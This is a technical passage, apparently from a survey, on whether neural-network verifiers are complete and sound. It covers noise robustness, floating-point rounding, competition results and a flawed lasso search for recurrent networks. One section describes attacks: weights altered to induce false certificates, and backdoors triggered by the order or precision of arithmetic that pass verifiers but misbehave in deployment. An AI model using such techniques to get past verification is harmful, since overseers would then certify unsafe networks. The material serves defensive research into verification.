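For the one-unit ReLU network with w = 1/2, q = 1/2 and L = 1. If the only known bound on the states is that they lie in [0, 100], then D = 100. The largest output within N steps is 6(1 − 2⁻ᴺ), and the upper bound on the output for sequences of any length is 6 + 94 · 2⁻ᴺ.

| N | Largest output within N steps | Bound for every length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.813 | 8.938 |
| 6 | 5.906 | 7.469 |
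| 9 | 5.988 | 6.184 |
| 10 | 5.994 | 6.092 |

The method refutes "v is at most 5.9" in six steps and proves "v is at most 6.1" in ten. It never settles "v is at most 6", which is true, because the largest output always stays below 6 and the bound stays above it. The inductive interval [0, 6] proves the property immediately, so the tie is not an obstacle for every method.

ReLU and tanh never stretch distances, so q can be the largest factor by which the weight matrix W stretches a vector. This factor depends on how distance is measured. The rotating network from the discussion of boxes can stretch the largest coordinate by a factor of 1.2, but it multiplies every vector's Euclidean length by 0.849. Its states stay within 4.67ε of 0. Within four steps its coordinates reach at most 1.46ε in absolute value, so at any step they reach at most 1.46ε + 0.849⁴ · 4.67ε, or about 3.88ε. Checking four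 steps therefore proves that both coordinates stay between −4ε and 4ε for sequences of any length, although no bounded box is inductive for this network.

For a tanh network, a δ-complete solver can replace the exact computation of M. The verifier chooses N so that LqᴺD is at most γ/2. It then checks whether the output can reach c − γ/2 within N steps, keeping the total tolerance on the output below γ/2. An "unsat" result proves that the output stays below c at every length, and a "δ-sat" result shows that some output exceeds c − γ. This procedure always halts, so it is complete up to the margin γ for unbounded properties of contracting networks, including smooth ones.

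The required horizon depends far more on q than on the margin. These are the horizons for a margin of one thousandth of LD:

| Factor q | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 688 |
| 0.9999 | 69,075 |

Most of these horizons are far too long for the complete solvers that Hosseini and colleagues timed on the lunar lander. The method also excludes networks that are meant to retain information indefinitely, because every contracting network loses information about its past over time.

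### Why ever finer digits do not survive noise

Exact safety is undecidable even for contracting networks, such as those that encode Post's correspondence problem. In these networks, each tile divides the old values of both fractions by at least 2, so runs that read the same tiles approach each other.

The undecidable cases have no margin. If the tiles have a solution, the search finds a point where p equals q. If they have none and the gap between p and q always stays above some positive number, a finite horizon is enough to prove it. The remaining puzzles have no solution, but their gap gets arbitrarily close to 0. The puzzle with only tile A is one of them, since its gap after n tiles is 2⁻ⁿ − 4⁻ⁿ. (This particular puzzle is easy to solve by other means.)

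Suppose that noise can shift each fraction by up to 0.001 at every step. After nine copies of tile A, the gap is 0.00195, so the noise can make p and q equal even though the rows differ. Like rounding, noise destroys the oldest part of each row first. A network that stores a word of unlimited length in ever finer digits can therefore no longer compare the two rows reliably.

Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, study what happens as the noise in each step of a system tends to zero. One of their models is a piecewise affine map, which applies one linear rule plus a constant in each of finitely many regions. A recurrent ReLU network with a constant input is a map of this kind. Asarin and Bouajjani assume rational coefficients and a bounded set of states, and let each step land anywhere within ε of the correct next state. A target is reachable under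 infinitesimal noise if the noisy system can reach it for every ε > 0.

An algorithm can provably confirm that a target is not reachable in this sense. It divides the state space into small cubes and builds a finite automaton that records which cubes lead to, or close to, which others. If the automaton cannot reach the target's cube, the real system cannot reach the target even with a little noise. Otherwise, the algorithm tries smaller cubes.

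Infinitesimal noise therefore reverses the situation in exact arithmetic: a search can now prove every safe system safe but cannot confirm every violation.

The proof that violations are hard to confirm adds a height coordinate to a map that simulates a Turing machine. The height starts at 2, and without noise it never changes. The target is reachable only if the height falls to 1. If the machine runs forever, noise of any size ε can lower the height by a little less than ε per step until it reaches 1. If the machine stops after T steps, small enough noise cannot lower the height to 1 in time. So the target is reachable under infinitesimal noise exactly when the machine never stops.

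Asarin and Bouajjani call a system robust if infinitesimal noise does not change which states can reach which others. For robust systems, the search for violations and the search with cubes together always give an answer, so reachability is decidable. Decidability depends on exactly how noise is defined. Asarin and Bouajjani point out that Thomas Henzinger showed reachability stays undecidable for hybrid systems that allow small perturbations of the trajectory.

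### Noisy steps that cover every length

Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, had already found a method for proving the safety of hybrid systems described by linear or polynomial formulas. It can fail on a safe system only if the system's safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2013), in *Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata*, restate the central lemma, which says that if the states are bounded and the noise level is ε, a computable number of noisy steps covers every state the noise-free system can ever reach.

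For a recurrent network, the lemma follows from a variation on the deletion argument for finite-state machines. If a run returns to within ε of an earlier state, the noisy network can jump from the earlier state to the later one and skip the steps between. If it always jumps to the last such return, it reaches the end of the run in at most as many steps as there are points at least ε apart that fit in the bounded region. A verifier can check that many steps of the noisy network, and if it finds no bad state, the original network is safe at every length.

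For one unit with states in [0, 100] and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1,001 steps. For 64 units with states in [−1, 1], it is more than 10⁸⁴ steps. This argument works without contraction, but the horizons it guarantees can be enormous.

In an example from Casagrande and colleagues, a number starts at 10, and each step moves it to any value between half its current value and the value itself. An exact search never finishes, because the lowest reachable value keeps falling towards 0. With ε = 0.5, the search stops in its third round and returns the range from −0.19 to 10.5. This proves that the number stays above −0.2, but it cannot prove that the number stays above 0, which is true only without noise.

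### Random noise and finite automata

Fränzle's method and the theorems of Asarin and Bouajjani allow the worst possible noise at each step. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, study random noise instead. They ask which sets of input words a noisy network can recognise, and prove that every such set is regular, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise it too. The theorem has three main assumptions:

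- The states lie in a bounded region.
- The noise has a probability density that is uniformly continuous on each of finitely many parts of that region.
- For some fixed ρ > 0, the network accepts every word in the set with probability at least ½ + ρ, and every other word with probability at most ½ − ρ.

The theorem holds however weak the noise is, even with the real weights that give noise-free networks unlimited power. The margin ρ also rules out Bollig's reduction, in which the probability of acceptance is exactly ½ when the tiles solve the puzzle and can be arbitrarily close to ½ when they do not.

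Maass and Orponen also show that this limit is tight. For every regular set of binary words, some recurrent network recognises that set without error, provided the noise can never move a unit by more than a small fixed amount. Such a network can store a bit indefinitely, so it can be robust without being contracting.

Gaussian noise has a more drastic effect because it occasionally moves a state a long way. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a recurrent network with this noise cannot even recognise the words that begin with 0. Each step multiplies the difference between any two probability distributions over states by at most 1 − c, for some c > 0 that depends on the noise. If the network has a reliability margin ρ, the last r symbols decide the answer for every longer word once (1 − c)ʳ is below 2ρ. For c = 0.01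 and ρ = 0.25, that takes 69 symbols. The calculation resembles the one for contracting networks, but here the noise is what makes the influence of earlier symbols fade.

These theorems limit what noisy networks can compute, but they do not directly provide a verifier. They apply only to networks that keep the margin ρ on every word, which a user would have to establish first. They also concern probabilities. Under Gaussian noise, "a bad output never occurs" may be false at the first step even for a network that is almost always safe.

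### When nobody knows the margin

The main objection to all these methods is that a user rarely knows the margin in advance. With a fixed δ, the procedure halts, but a "δ-sat" answer may be a false alarm. Gao and colleagues suggest trying a smaller δ when the goal is a proof. If the network is safe by a positive margin, repeatedly reducing δ eventually gives "unsat". In a tie, the process may continue forever, and the user cannot tell a tie from a very small margin.

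Two recent works specify what a user must know or prove. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) calls a safety problem δ-robust if a perturbation of level δ does not change the answer. It shows that an algorithm can decide robust safety exactly for such problems, but the user has to supply a suitable δ. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) gives a proof system that is complete for robust reachability properties of hybrid systems. Unlike Cook's theorem, this completeness result does not rely on an oracle.

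In *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems*, Neumann (2025) avoids choosing a margin by redefining "complete". An algorithm receives increasingly accurate approximations of a continuous function, a starting point and a closed set, and must decide whether applying the function repeatedly ever takes the point out of the set. No correct algorithm can halt on every input, because at the boundary between "yes" and "no" inputs, an approximation of any finite accuracy is consistent with both answers. Neumann therefore calls an algorithm complete if it halts on every instance whose answer stays the same under all sufficiently small perturbations.

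Neumann's algorithm encloses longer and longer parts of the run with increasing accuracy. It stops if the run has clearly left the set, or if it finds a region inside the set that the function maps into itself with a margin. For the one-unit network with w = 1/2 and a constant input of 3, such a region exists for the property "v is at most 6.1" but not for "v is at most 6", because the run approaches 6 and the region would have to include points above it. Neumann proves that no correct algorithm halts on more instances of the general problem than his does.

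The usual reply to the objection is that boundary cases matter little in practice. Fränzle considers them pathological, since real systems always have some noise. Gao and colleagues argue that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe. Neumann shows that the instances on which his algorithm halts are dense, so an arbitrarily small change can turn any boundary case into one the algorithm solves.

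This reply is convincing for a threshold such as 6, which an engineer could usually replace with 6.1. It is less convincing for properties that a network's design guarantees. "The output of a ReLU unit is never negative" is true whatever the weights are, but it has no margin, because the output can be exactly 0 and noise added after the unit would violate the property. Neumann similarly notes that, in a restricted class of functions, an answer may be stable under every change the class allows but not under arbitrary changes. Casagrande and colleagues add that robust models are a poor fit for multistable systems, which can settle into one of several states. A recurrent network that stores a bit is multistable, and a small disturbance near the boundary between its two resting states can change which one it reaches.

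On a digital computer, the disturbance is usually rounding error, which is the same every time the program repeats a calculation, so the theorems about random noise do not apply. A proof still holds if its margin is larger than the total effect of rounding.

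## From proofs about real numbers to deployed arithmetic

Most complete verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, so a property proved for the exact network can fail for the deployed one. The verifier's own rounding can also produce a wrong verdict, even about the exact network. Using exact fractions in the verifier prevents these errors but doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

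### The one-unit network in 32-bit arithmetic

With w = 1/2 and exact arithmetic, v stays below 6 at every length. A 32-bit floating-point number (float32) has 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers are s = 2⁻²¹ (about 0.00000048) apart between 4 and 8, and half that between 2 and 4. Halving v loses no digits here, so each step rounds only once, when the program adds the input 3.

| Step | v/2 + 3 before rounding | Stored value |
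|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| 22 | 6 − 3s | 6 − 3s |
| 23 | 6 − 1.5s | 6 − 2s |
| 24 | 6 − s | 6 − s |
| 25 | 6 − 0.5s | 6 |
| 26 | 6 | 6 |

The first 22 values are exact, because 6 − 6 · 2⁻ᵗ fits into 24 binary digits until then. At step 23 the result lies midway between 6 − 2s and 6 − s. Since 6 is an even multiple of s, the "ties to even" rule rounds it to 6 − 2s. At step 25 the same rule rounds the result to 6, while the exact network's value is still 0.375s below 6.

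Higher precision delays the step at which the state reaches 6 but does not prevent it. With p significant bits, the state reaches 6 at step p + 1, which is step 9 in bfloat16, step 12 in float16 and step 54 in float64. If float32 arithmetic truncates instead of rounding to nearest, the state stops at 6 − s and never reaches 6.

The program satisfies "v is at most 6" at every length. Because rounding preserves order, a state of at most 6 and an input of at most 3 cannot produce a stored value above 6.

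### How rounding error accumulates

Let e be the largest error that rounding adds in one step, and let q be the stretching factor from the contraction argument, which may now be 1 or more. If the computed state is off by Eₜ₋₁ before a step, the exact step turns this into at most qEₜ₋₁, and rounding adds at most e:

Eₜ ≤ qEₜ₋₁ + e, with E₀ = 0

Applying the inequality T times gives

E_T ≤ e(1 + q + q² + … + qᵀ⁻¹) = e(1 − qᵀ)/(1 − q)

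for any q other than 1. For q = 1, every term of the sum is 1, so the bound is Te. The table gives the bound in units of e.

| Factor q | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no bound |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 137,796 | 2.5 × 10⁴² | no bound |

For the one-unit network, q = 1/2 and e = s/2, so the float32 state is always within s of the exact state. The largest error in the run above is s/2, at step 23.

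A margin that covers one pass may be too small for a long run. Suppose the exact network keeps its output away from the threshold by 100 times the one-step error. For q = 0.99, that margin is enough for every length. For q = 1, the error bound reaches the margin at step 100, and for q = 1.1, the guarantee ends after 25 steps. These are worst-case bounds. Real errors often cancel, but a proof can rely on this only if the cancellation is also proved.

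The linear bound for q = 1 assumes that e stays fixed, but e changes if the state grows, because larger floating-point numbers are further apart. With w = 1 and a constant input of 3, the float32 state is exactly 3t for about 5.6 million steps. Soon after, rounding turns almost every addition of 3 into an addition of 4. After 18,175,318 steps the state reaches 67,108,864, while the exact value is 54,525,954. The next float32 number is then 8 higher, so adding 3 has no effect and the state stops growing. The program therefore satisfies "v stays below 70 million" at every length, although the exact network eventually violates it.

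The same freezing affects language models that store their recurrent state in few bits. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) describes the usual remedy, error feedback, which stores the rounding error and adds it back before the next write. Storing the error takes another 16 bits per number, so a 4-bit state needs 20 bits per number during generation.

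Random rounding helps on average, but a safety property must hold on every run. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) proves, for a simple decaying state, that errors from different steps can reinforce one another under rounding to nearest. If the program instead rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, these interactions vanish in expectation. In the one-unit example, however, random rounding takes the state from 6 − s to 6 with probability 1/2 at each step, so the state eventually reaches 6 with probability 1.

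*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of a 4-billion-parameter language model when its recurrent state was stored in 4 bits and in 32 bits. When the 4-bit state was also used to compute later states, the KL divergence between the predictions (a distance between probability distributions) grew with length and reached 0.136 after 128,000 tokens, so a test on short texts would have missed most of it. When a 32-bit copy carried the recurrence and the 4-bit copy was used only to compute outputs, the divergence was 0.0038.

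Rounding can also remove the contraction on which an unbounded proof depends. In a minGRU, the decay is 1 − z, where the gate value z is above 0, so the decay is always below 1 in exact arithmetic. But 1 − z rounds to exactly 1 once z falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in float32, and already at z = 1/512 in bfloat16. A channel's past state, which should slowly decay, then persists indefinitely, and q rises to 1.

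### Proofs that the program refutes

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that a complete verifier can issue false robustness certificates for feed-forward networks and described how to search for inputs that refute them.

Complete verifiers seem especially vulnerable to rounding error because their answers leave no margin for it. An incomplete method that overestimates a network's sensitivity might unintentionally leave enough margin to cover rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this possibility on a certifier that computes with exact fractions and whose code Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. It certifies an image if the gap between the two highest class scores is larger than the most that any allowed change to the image could alter that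 gap.

The slack was not enough to prevent false certificates. For each of three float32 image classifiers, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs that each prove a certificate false. These certificates allowed input changes of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes people normally test, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, the search found no false certificate for a test image. Murray concludes that the certifier is sound in practice for these models, but only because their rounding errors happen to be small, which the certifier never checks.

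An attacker who controls the weights can make those errors large. Murray added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In float32, numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the addition rounds away small differences that the later subtraction can't restore. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. A search refuted 24 of these certificates. On a similarly altered model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

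### When the order of additions decides the answer

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and different software versions may split them differently. Some chips also multiply and add with a single rounding instead of two. The same weights can therefore define different floating-point networks.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, whose definition of completeness appeared earlier, built networks that exploit this. They distinguish theoretical soundness, bounding the exact output, from practical soundness, bounding the outputs the deployed program can produce. Their networks contain backdoors triggered by the order or precision of the arithmetic instead of by a special input, so the network behaves well in the arithmetic the verifier assumes and badly in the deployment environment. Every verifier they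 tested was vulnerable, including methods that control their own rounding.

A detector for the order of additions needs only three terms:

z = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The exact value is 1. A float32 program that adds from left to right gets 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. A program that cancels the two large terms first gets 1. Recurrence can turn this single error into a growing one:

vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + 1 − z), with v₀ = 0

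In exact arithmetic, v is always 0. In the left-to-right program, v rises by 1 per step and reaches 16 at step 16. If a verifier cancels the large terms first, it computes z = 1 without rounding, so its proof that v stays at 0 contains no numerical mistake.

Routine speed optimizations also change the order of operations. Liou and colleagues speed up state space models by storing recent inputs and adding them to the saved state in batches. They state that the outputs match the usual method "up to floating-point differences". When the model drafts several tokens ahead, the timing of each write to the saved state depends on how many drafted tokens it accepts. A bit-exact proof for the usual program would not automatically cover the faster one.

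Even Murray's experiments needed a fixed execution environment. TensorFlow's float32 code replaces extremely small numbers with 0, unlike standard floating-point arithmetic, so Murray ran the models in a single-threaded program that rounds every operation separately.

### Rounding inside the verifier

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of most leading verifiers and their implementations. The proofs assume exact bounds, but the code computes bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

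Mixed-integer solvers add another source of error, because many accept any value within about 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. In the "big-M" encoding of a ReLU, the constraint y ≤ Mδ should force the output y to be 0 when δ = 0. If M = 1,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0, y can be as large as 0.01. In an unrolled network with w = 1, an error of up to 0.01 can enter this way at every step.

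A rounding error may produce a false counterexample, which a user can expose by running the network on the reported inputs. It may also put a bound on the wrong side of a threshold, which can lead the solver to discard a region containing a real violation and report "safe". This second error is harder to notice because the user has no inputs to test.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Rounding in the verifier | Rounding in the network's program | Main cost |
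|---|---|---|---|
| Outward rounding | Covered | Covered only for matching precision and order of operations | Looser bounds |
| Bit-exact encoding | Covered if the solver is exact | Covered for one specified program | A much harder search |
| Error bound added to the invariant | Needs an exact or outward-rounded check | Covered for every program that keeps to the error bound | Properties with little margin become unprovable |
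| Proof checking | Covered | Covered only if the proof models rounding | Large proofs and slow exact arithmetic |

**Outward rounding** means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. In float32, the upper bound for the one-unit network reaches 6 at step 24. The verifier then cannot prove "v stays below 6", although this is true of the exact network, so it is still sound but no longer complete.

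In float64, the upper bound at step 25 is still 6 − 0.375s, so the verifier correctly proves that the exact network stays below 6 up to that step. The float32 program, however, reaches 6 at step 25. Outward rounding covers the program only if the verifier uses the same precision and performs the same operations in the same order. Each result that the program rounds to nearest then lies between the verifier's outward-rounded bounds.

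The bounds can become too loose to use. GPUPoly is a verifier that covers float32 execution by adding rounding terms throughout its analysis. Murray ran it on five image classifiers. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, it verified 49.43% of the test images (counting only correctly classified ones) with float64 analysis and 0.02% with its float32 analysis.

**Bit-exact encodings** describe the program itself, including each rounding. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, do this for networks that run in integer arithmetic. To see how linear constraints can express rounding, take the one-unit network that stores only multiples of 0.5 and truncates. If the old state is n half-steps and the input is m half-steps, the argument of the ReLU is n/2 + m half-steps. When this is not negative, the new state is the whole number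 k that satisfies

2k ≤ n + 2m ≤ 2k + 1

There is only one such k, so the constraint reproduces truncation exactly. Rounding to nearest with ties to even needs more variables to determine whether a number is even.

Floating-point arithmetic is harder to encode than fixed-point arithmetic. In fixed-point addition, each digit of the result depends only on the digits in the same position and a carry, but floating-point addition first requires shifting one of the numbers so that their digits line up. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* obtains a PSPACE upper bound for the floating-point version of its bit-by-bit method by fixing the number of exponent bits.

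Manino and colleagues found that ESBMC, a verifier for C programs, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones on the 912 tasks in their benchmark when it had no model of the mathematical library. It ran out of time on 539 tasks and out of memory on the other 211. CBMC, another C verifier, gave 371 correct verdicts but also 121 false alarms. When CBMC was given the source code of one library's mathematical functions, its false alarms fell to 25. A bit-exact proof about a tanh network must therefore specify which library computes tanh.

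**Adding an error bound to the invariant** avoids modelling every bit. A set is inductive for the program if every exact step from it ends inside the set with at least e to spare. For the interval from 0 to c and w = 1/2, this requires

c/2 + 3 + e ≤ c, or c ≥ 6 + 2e

With e = s/2, the smallest suitable c is 6 + s, the next float32 number above 6. This proves "v stays below 6.1" for the program at every length. It does not prove "v is at most 6", which is also true but leaves no room for the error term. Since e depends on the size of the states, the verifier must check that the states within the invariant are small enough for the value of e it uses.

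Murray uses the same idea for feed-forward networks. The float32 output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so no sensitivity bound applies to it directly. The argument therefore moves from the float32 output at the original image to the exact output, then to the exact output at the changed image, and finally to the float32 output there. It subtracts an error bound at both crossings. The bound for each layer has the form

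Dₗ = αₗDₗ₋₁ + βₗ

where β is the new rounding error and α is the layer's stretching factor plus a small correction. This is the recursion for recurrent networks with layers in place of steps. If an unrolled network uses the same weights at every step and its states stay bounded, α and β can stay fixed, and the error has a finite limit when α is below 1. For the rotating matrix that made boxes grow without limit, the correction is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so α stays close to 0.849.

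The bound holds for any order in which the program adds the terms of a sum, so it covers the reordering that a parallel processor may introduce. It assumes that no number overflows, which Murray's certifier checks layer by layer. It does not cover tanh or sigmoid, whose implementations add their own rounding errors, so LSTM and GRU networks would need an extended theory.

Accounting for float32 rounding lowered the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% for digits and from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. Comparing each run with a float64 run of the same model gave tighter error bounds and raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. At float16, Murray's method certified nothing on any model. The rounding correction grows with the number of terms in a sum, and at float16 the CIFAR-10 network's 3,072 inputs are already enough to make it useless.

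**Proof checking** separates the search for a proof from its verification. A fast solver may round freely while it searches, as long as it produces evidence that a small, trusted program can check exactly. For "every step from [0, 6] stays in [0, 6]", the evidence can be the two multipliers from Farkas' lemma, and the checker only has to add up the inequalities in exact fractions. It must do this for every branch the solver explored, so the evidence can be very large.

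Exact arithmetic can also be slow. Computing the stretching factors of the CIFAR-10 network took tens of hours with fractions, but 19.5 seconds with Murray's float64 method, which tracks rounding error. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the Python code that produces the certificates is not verified.

A formal proof and exact arithmetic do not help if the theorem is about the wrong network. The certifier that Murray refuted had both, but its theorem was true of the real-valued network and not of the deployed one.

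### Stating which network a proof covers

Xie and Alanwar are precise about what their certificates cover. They limit them to the network in real arithmetic and specify that its constants are the float64 values in their code. Specifying the constants matters because a decimal such as 0.1 has no exact binary form, so even the "exact" network depends on which rounded weights it uses.

They treat their verifier's rounding separately. They computed the certificates in float64, then rechecked most of them with outward rounding. For the recheck, they assume that the library functions for exponentials, logarithms, tanh and square roots are off by at most two units in the last digit, which they measured on their own machine but did not prove. They list the results they did not recheck, including the bounds from disks and zonotopes.

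## When a claim of completeness is accurate

To be accurate, a claim of completeness must specify the networks, the arithmetic, the range of sequence lengths, the allowed inputs, the form of any invariant, and what the program does when it runs out of time.

### Rewording vague claims

| Element | Vague claim | Accurate rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Network and activation | "Complete for recurrent networks" | "Complete at any fixed horizon for Elman networks with ReLU units and rational weights" |
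| Arithmetic | "The deployed network is safe" | "The exact network is safe, and so is any program whose rounding error is smaller than the property's margin" |
| Admitted inputs | "Decides whether the controller is safe in use" | "Decides whether it is safe for every sequence that our piecewise-linear model of the environment allows" |
| Horizon | "Verifies safety for all time" | "Always answers up to a chosen horizon, and may answer 'unknown' for longer sequences" |
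| Template | "Finds an invariant if there is one" | "Finds a box that proves the property if such a box exists" |
| Timeout | "Solves every instance" | "Would halt on every instance; the program stops after 1,000 seconds and reports a timeout" |

A verifier's answer depends on which input sequences it admits, which is easy to overlook. In the one-unit network with w = 1, "v stays below 16" fails at step 6 if each input can be anything between −3 and 3. But if the real sensor always follows a positive reading with a negative one of equal size, v never exceeds 3 and the property holds at every length. A complete verifier that accepts only a separate range for each step reports "unsafe", which is correct for its own class of inputs, even though the system in use is safe.

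*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) describes the unrolling method of Akintunde and colleagues as complete and adds that it handles only properties that depend on a bounded part of each run. With this restriction stated, the claim is accurate about sequence length, though it still does not cover the arithmetic.

### Complete algorithms and timed-out runs

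Completeness is a property of an algorithm with unlimited time and memory, whereas the yearly VNN-COMP competition tests programs that have limited amounts of both. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 instances in the main track. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The overview of the benchmarks lists no recurrent network, but the tools accept the kind of feed-forward network that unrolling a recurrent network produces.

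The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave 3,164 correct answers (94%), of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. It received one penalty, and the other 208 instances ended without an answer. Several of the other tools show how little the success rate depends on completeness:

| Tool | How its developers describe it | Correct answers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | Deliberately incomplete | 1,551 | 14 |
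| nnenum | Complete for ReLU networks | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | "Safe" answers may be wrong | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | Complete, by splitting the input region | 254 | 955 |

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, computes bounds once, and stops without an answer if neither step settles the instance. It still gave more correct answers than nnenum, partly because nnenum entered fewer benchmarks. On the benchmarks both entered, the result depended on the networks and the time limit. On small collision-avoidance networks, nnenum answered 183 of 186 instances and SuperSimple answered 92. On larger image classifiers, with about 30 seconds per instance, nnenum answered 22 of 180 and SuperSimple answered 147.

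SobolBox bases its "safe" answers on sampled outputs, which can miss a violation, but it answered all 92 instances of two benchmarks correctly. Agate lost points because a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. A correct proof that an algorithm is complete does not rule out such bugs in its implementation.

A timeout also depends more on the tool and the machine than on whether the question is decidable. The questions about the collision-avoidance networks were always decidable, but verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each.

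Kaulen built a harder benchmark from image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 (5%) timed out, with a share of 14% for one of the six networks. He then chose 60 questions of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of these and the runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 33. One of Vibecheck's answers was a counterexample, found in 4.2 seconds, that α,β-CROWN missed.

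A verdict scored as "correct" may still be wrong, because the organisers usually don't know the true answer. They accept a "safe" verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On 200 questions about vision transformers, a tool called ACT received credit for 200 proofs, while the next best tool had 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark is unlikely to expose a wrong "safe" verdict because its designers had already removed most images on which an attack could fool the model.

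Until 2026, the rules also let counterexamples miss the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

For recurrent networks, it matters whether a run ended in a timeout or in "unknown". A complete bounded verifier that times out would eventually return an answer if given more time. If a search for an invariant ends in "unknown", its template may contain no proof, as with many of the 931 queries that Jacoby and colleagues' tool left undecided. A search for violations over all lengths that is still running may never stop. If a results table merges these cases, users can't tell from it what to try next.

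### A state that two paths share

Hosseini and colleagues call one search complete, although it can never return "true". It looks for a lasso, which is a path that avoids a goal and returns to an earlier state. A lasso refutes a property such as "the pendulum eventually reaches the upright position", because the system can repeat the loop forever. The controller's hidden state must also repeat, because otherwise the controller may act differently the second time.

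Hosseini and colleagues argue that the search is complete because it returns "false" only when a lasso exists. That would show that every "false" answer is correct, which is usually called soundness of refutation.

But the algorithm as printed can return a wrong "false". It starts with the set of initial states outside the goal. At each step it computes the states outside the goal that the system can reach from the previous set, and it returns "false" as soon as the new set shares a state with any earlier one. Consider a system that can start in a or b and moves from a to b, from b to c, and from c to the goal, where it stays:

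| Step | Run from a | Run from b | States outside the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | b | a, b |
| 1 | b | c | b, c |
| 2 | c | goal | c |
| 3 | goal | goal | none |

Both runs reach the goal within three steps, so the property is true. But the sets at steps 0 and 1 share b, so the algorithm stops at step 1 and returns "false". No path has repeated a state, because one run starts in b and the other arrives there a step later. The published proof assumes that when two sets share a state, a single path visits it at both times.

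The same error can occur with ReLU networks. Let vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ − 1), let v start anywhere from 2 to 3, and let the goal be v = 0. After one step v lies between 1 and 2, so the starting set and the next set share the value 2, although every run reaches 0 within three steps. This overlap can happen whenever the system starts somewhere in a region and moves through it slowly. A large hidden state makes it less likely, because the sets overlap only if two runs also agree in every coordinate of memory. With a single starting state and no choice at any step, there is only one path, and the printed test is correct.

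The repair is to look for the repetition on one path. A mixed-integer solver gets variables for the states s₀ to sₜ and these constraints:

- s₀ is an initial state,
- each later state follows from the one before it,
- none of the states is in the goal, and
- sₜ equals some earlier state.

The recursive encoding for bounded properties already contains the first two conditions. In both examples the solver now finds no solution, because no run returns to an earlier state before it reaches the goal. The definition in the paper's text does require a single path, but that path has to avoid the goal only from step 1 onward, so a run that starts in the goal and then leaves it forever would wrongly count as a violation. The constraints above start at step 0, as the printed algorithm does.

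The repaired search is sound when it returns "false", but it is still incomplete. For example, with w = 1/2, a constant input of 3 and exact arithmetic, the one-unit network never reaches 6 and never repeats a state. The property "v eventually reaches 6" is therefore false, but the search returns "unknown" at every depth. In fixed-width arithmetic, the number of states is finite, and a run that avoids the goal for that many steps must repeat a state. A search to that depth finds a lasso whenever the property is false, so the verifier can return "true" if the search finds none.

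Hosseini and colleagues ran the search to depth 20 on three pendulum controllers. For the largest, which has two recurrent layers of 10 units, the runs for three of the four goals reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. It is not possible to tell from the published results whether the code contains the same error as the printed algorithm.

### Which formulas each method can settle

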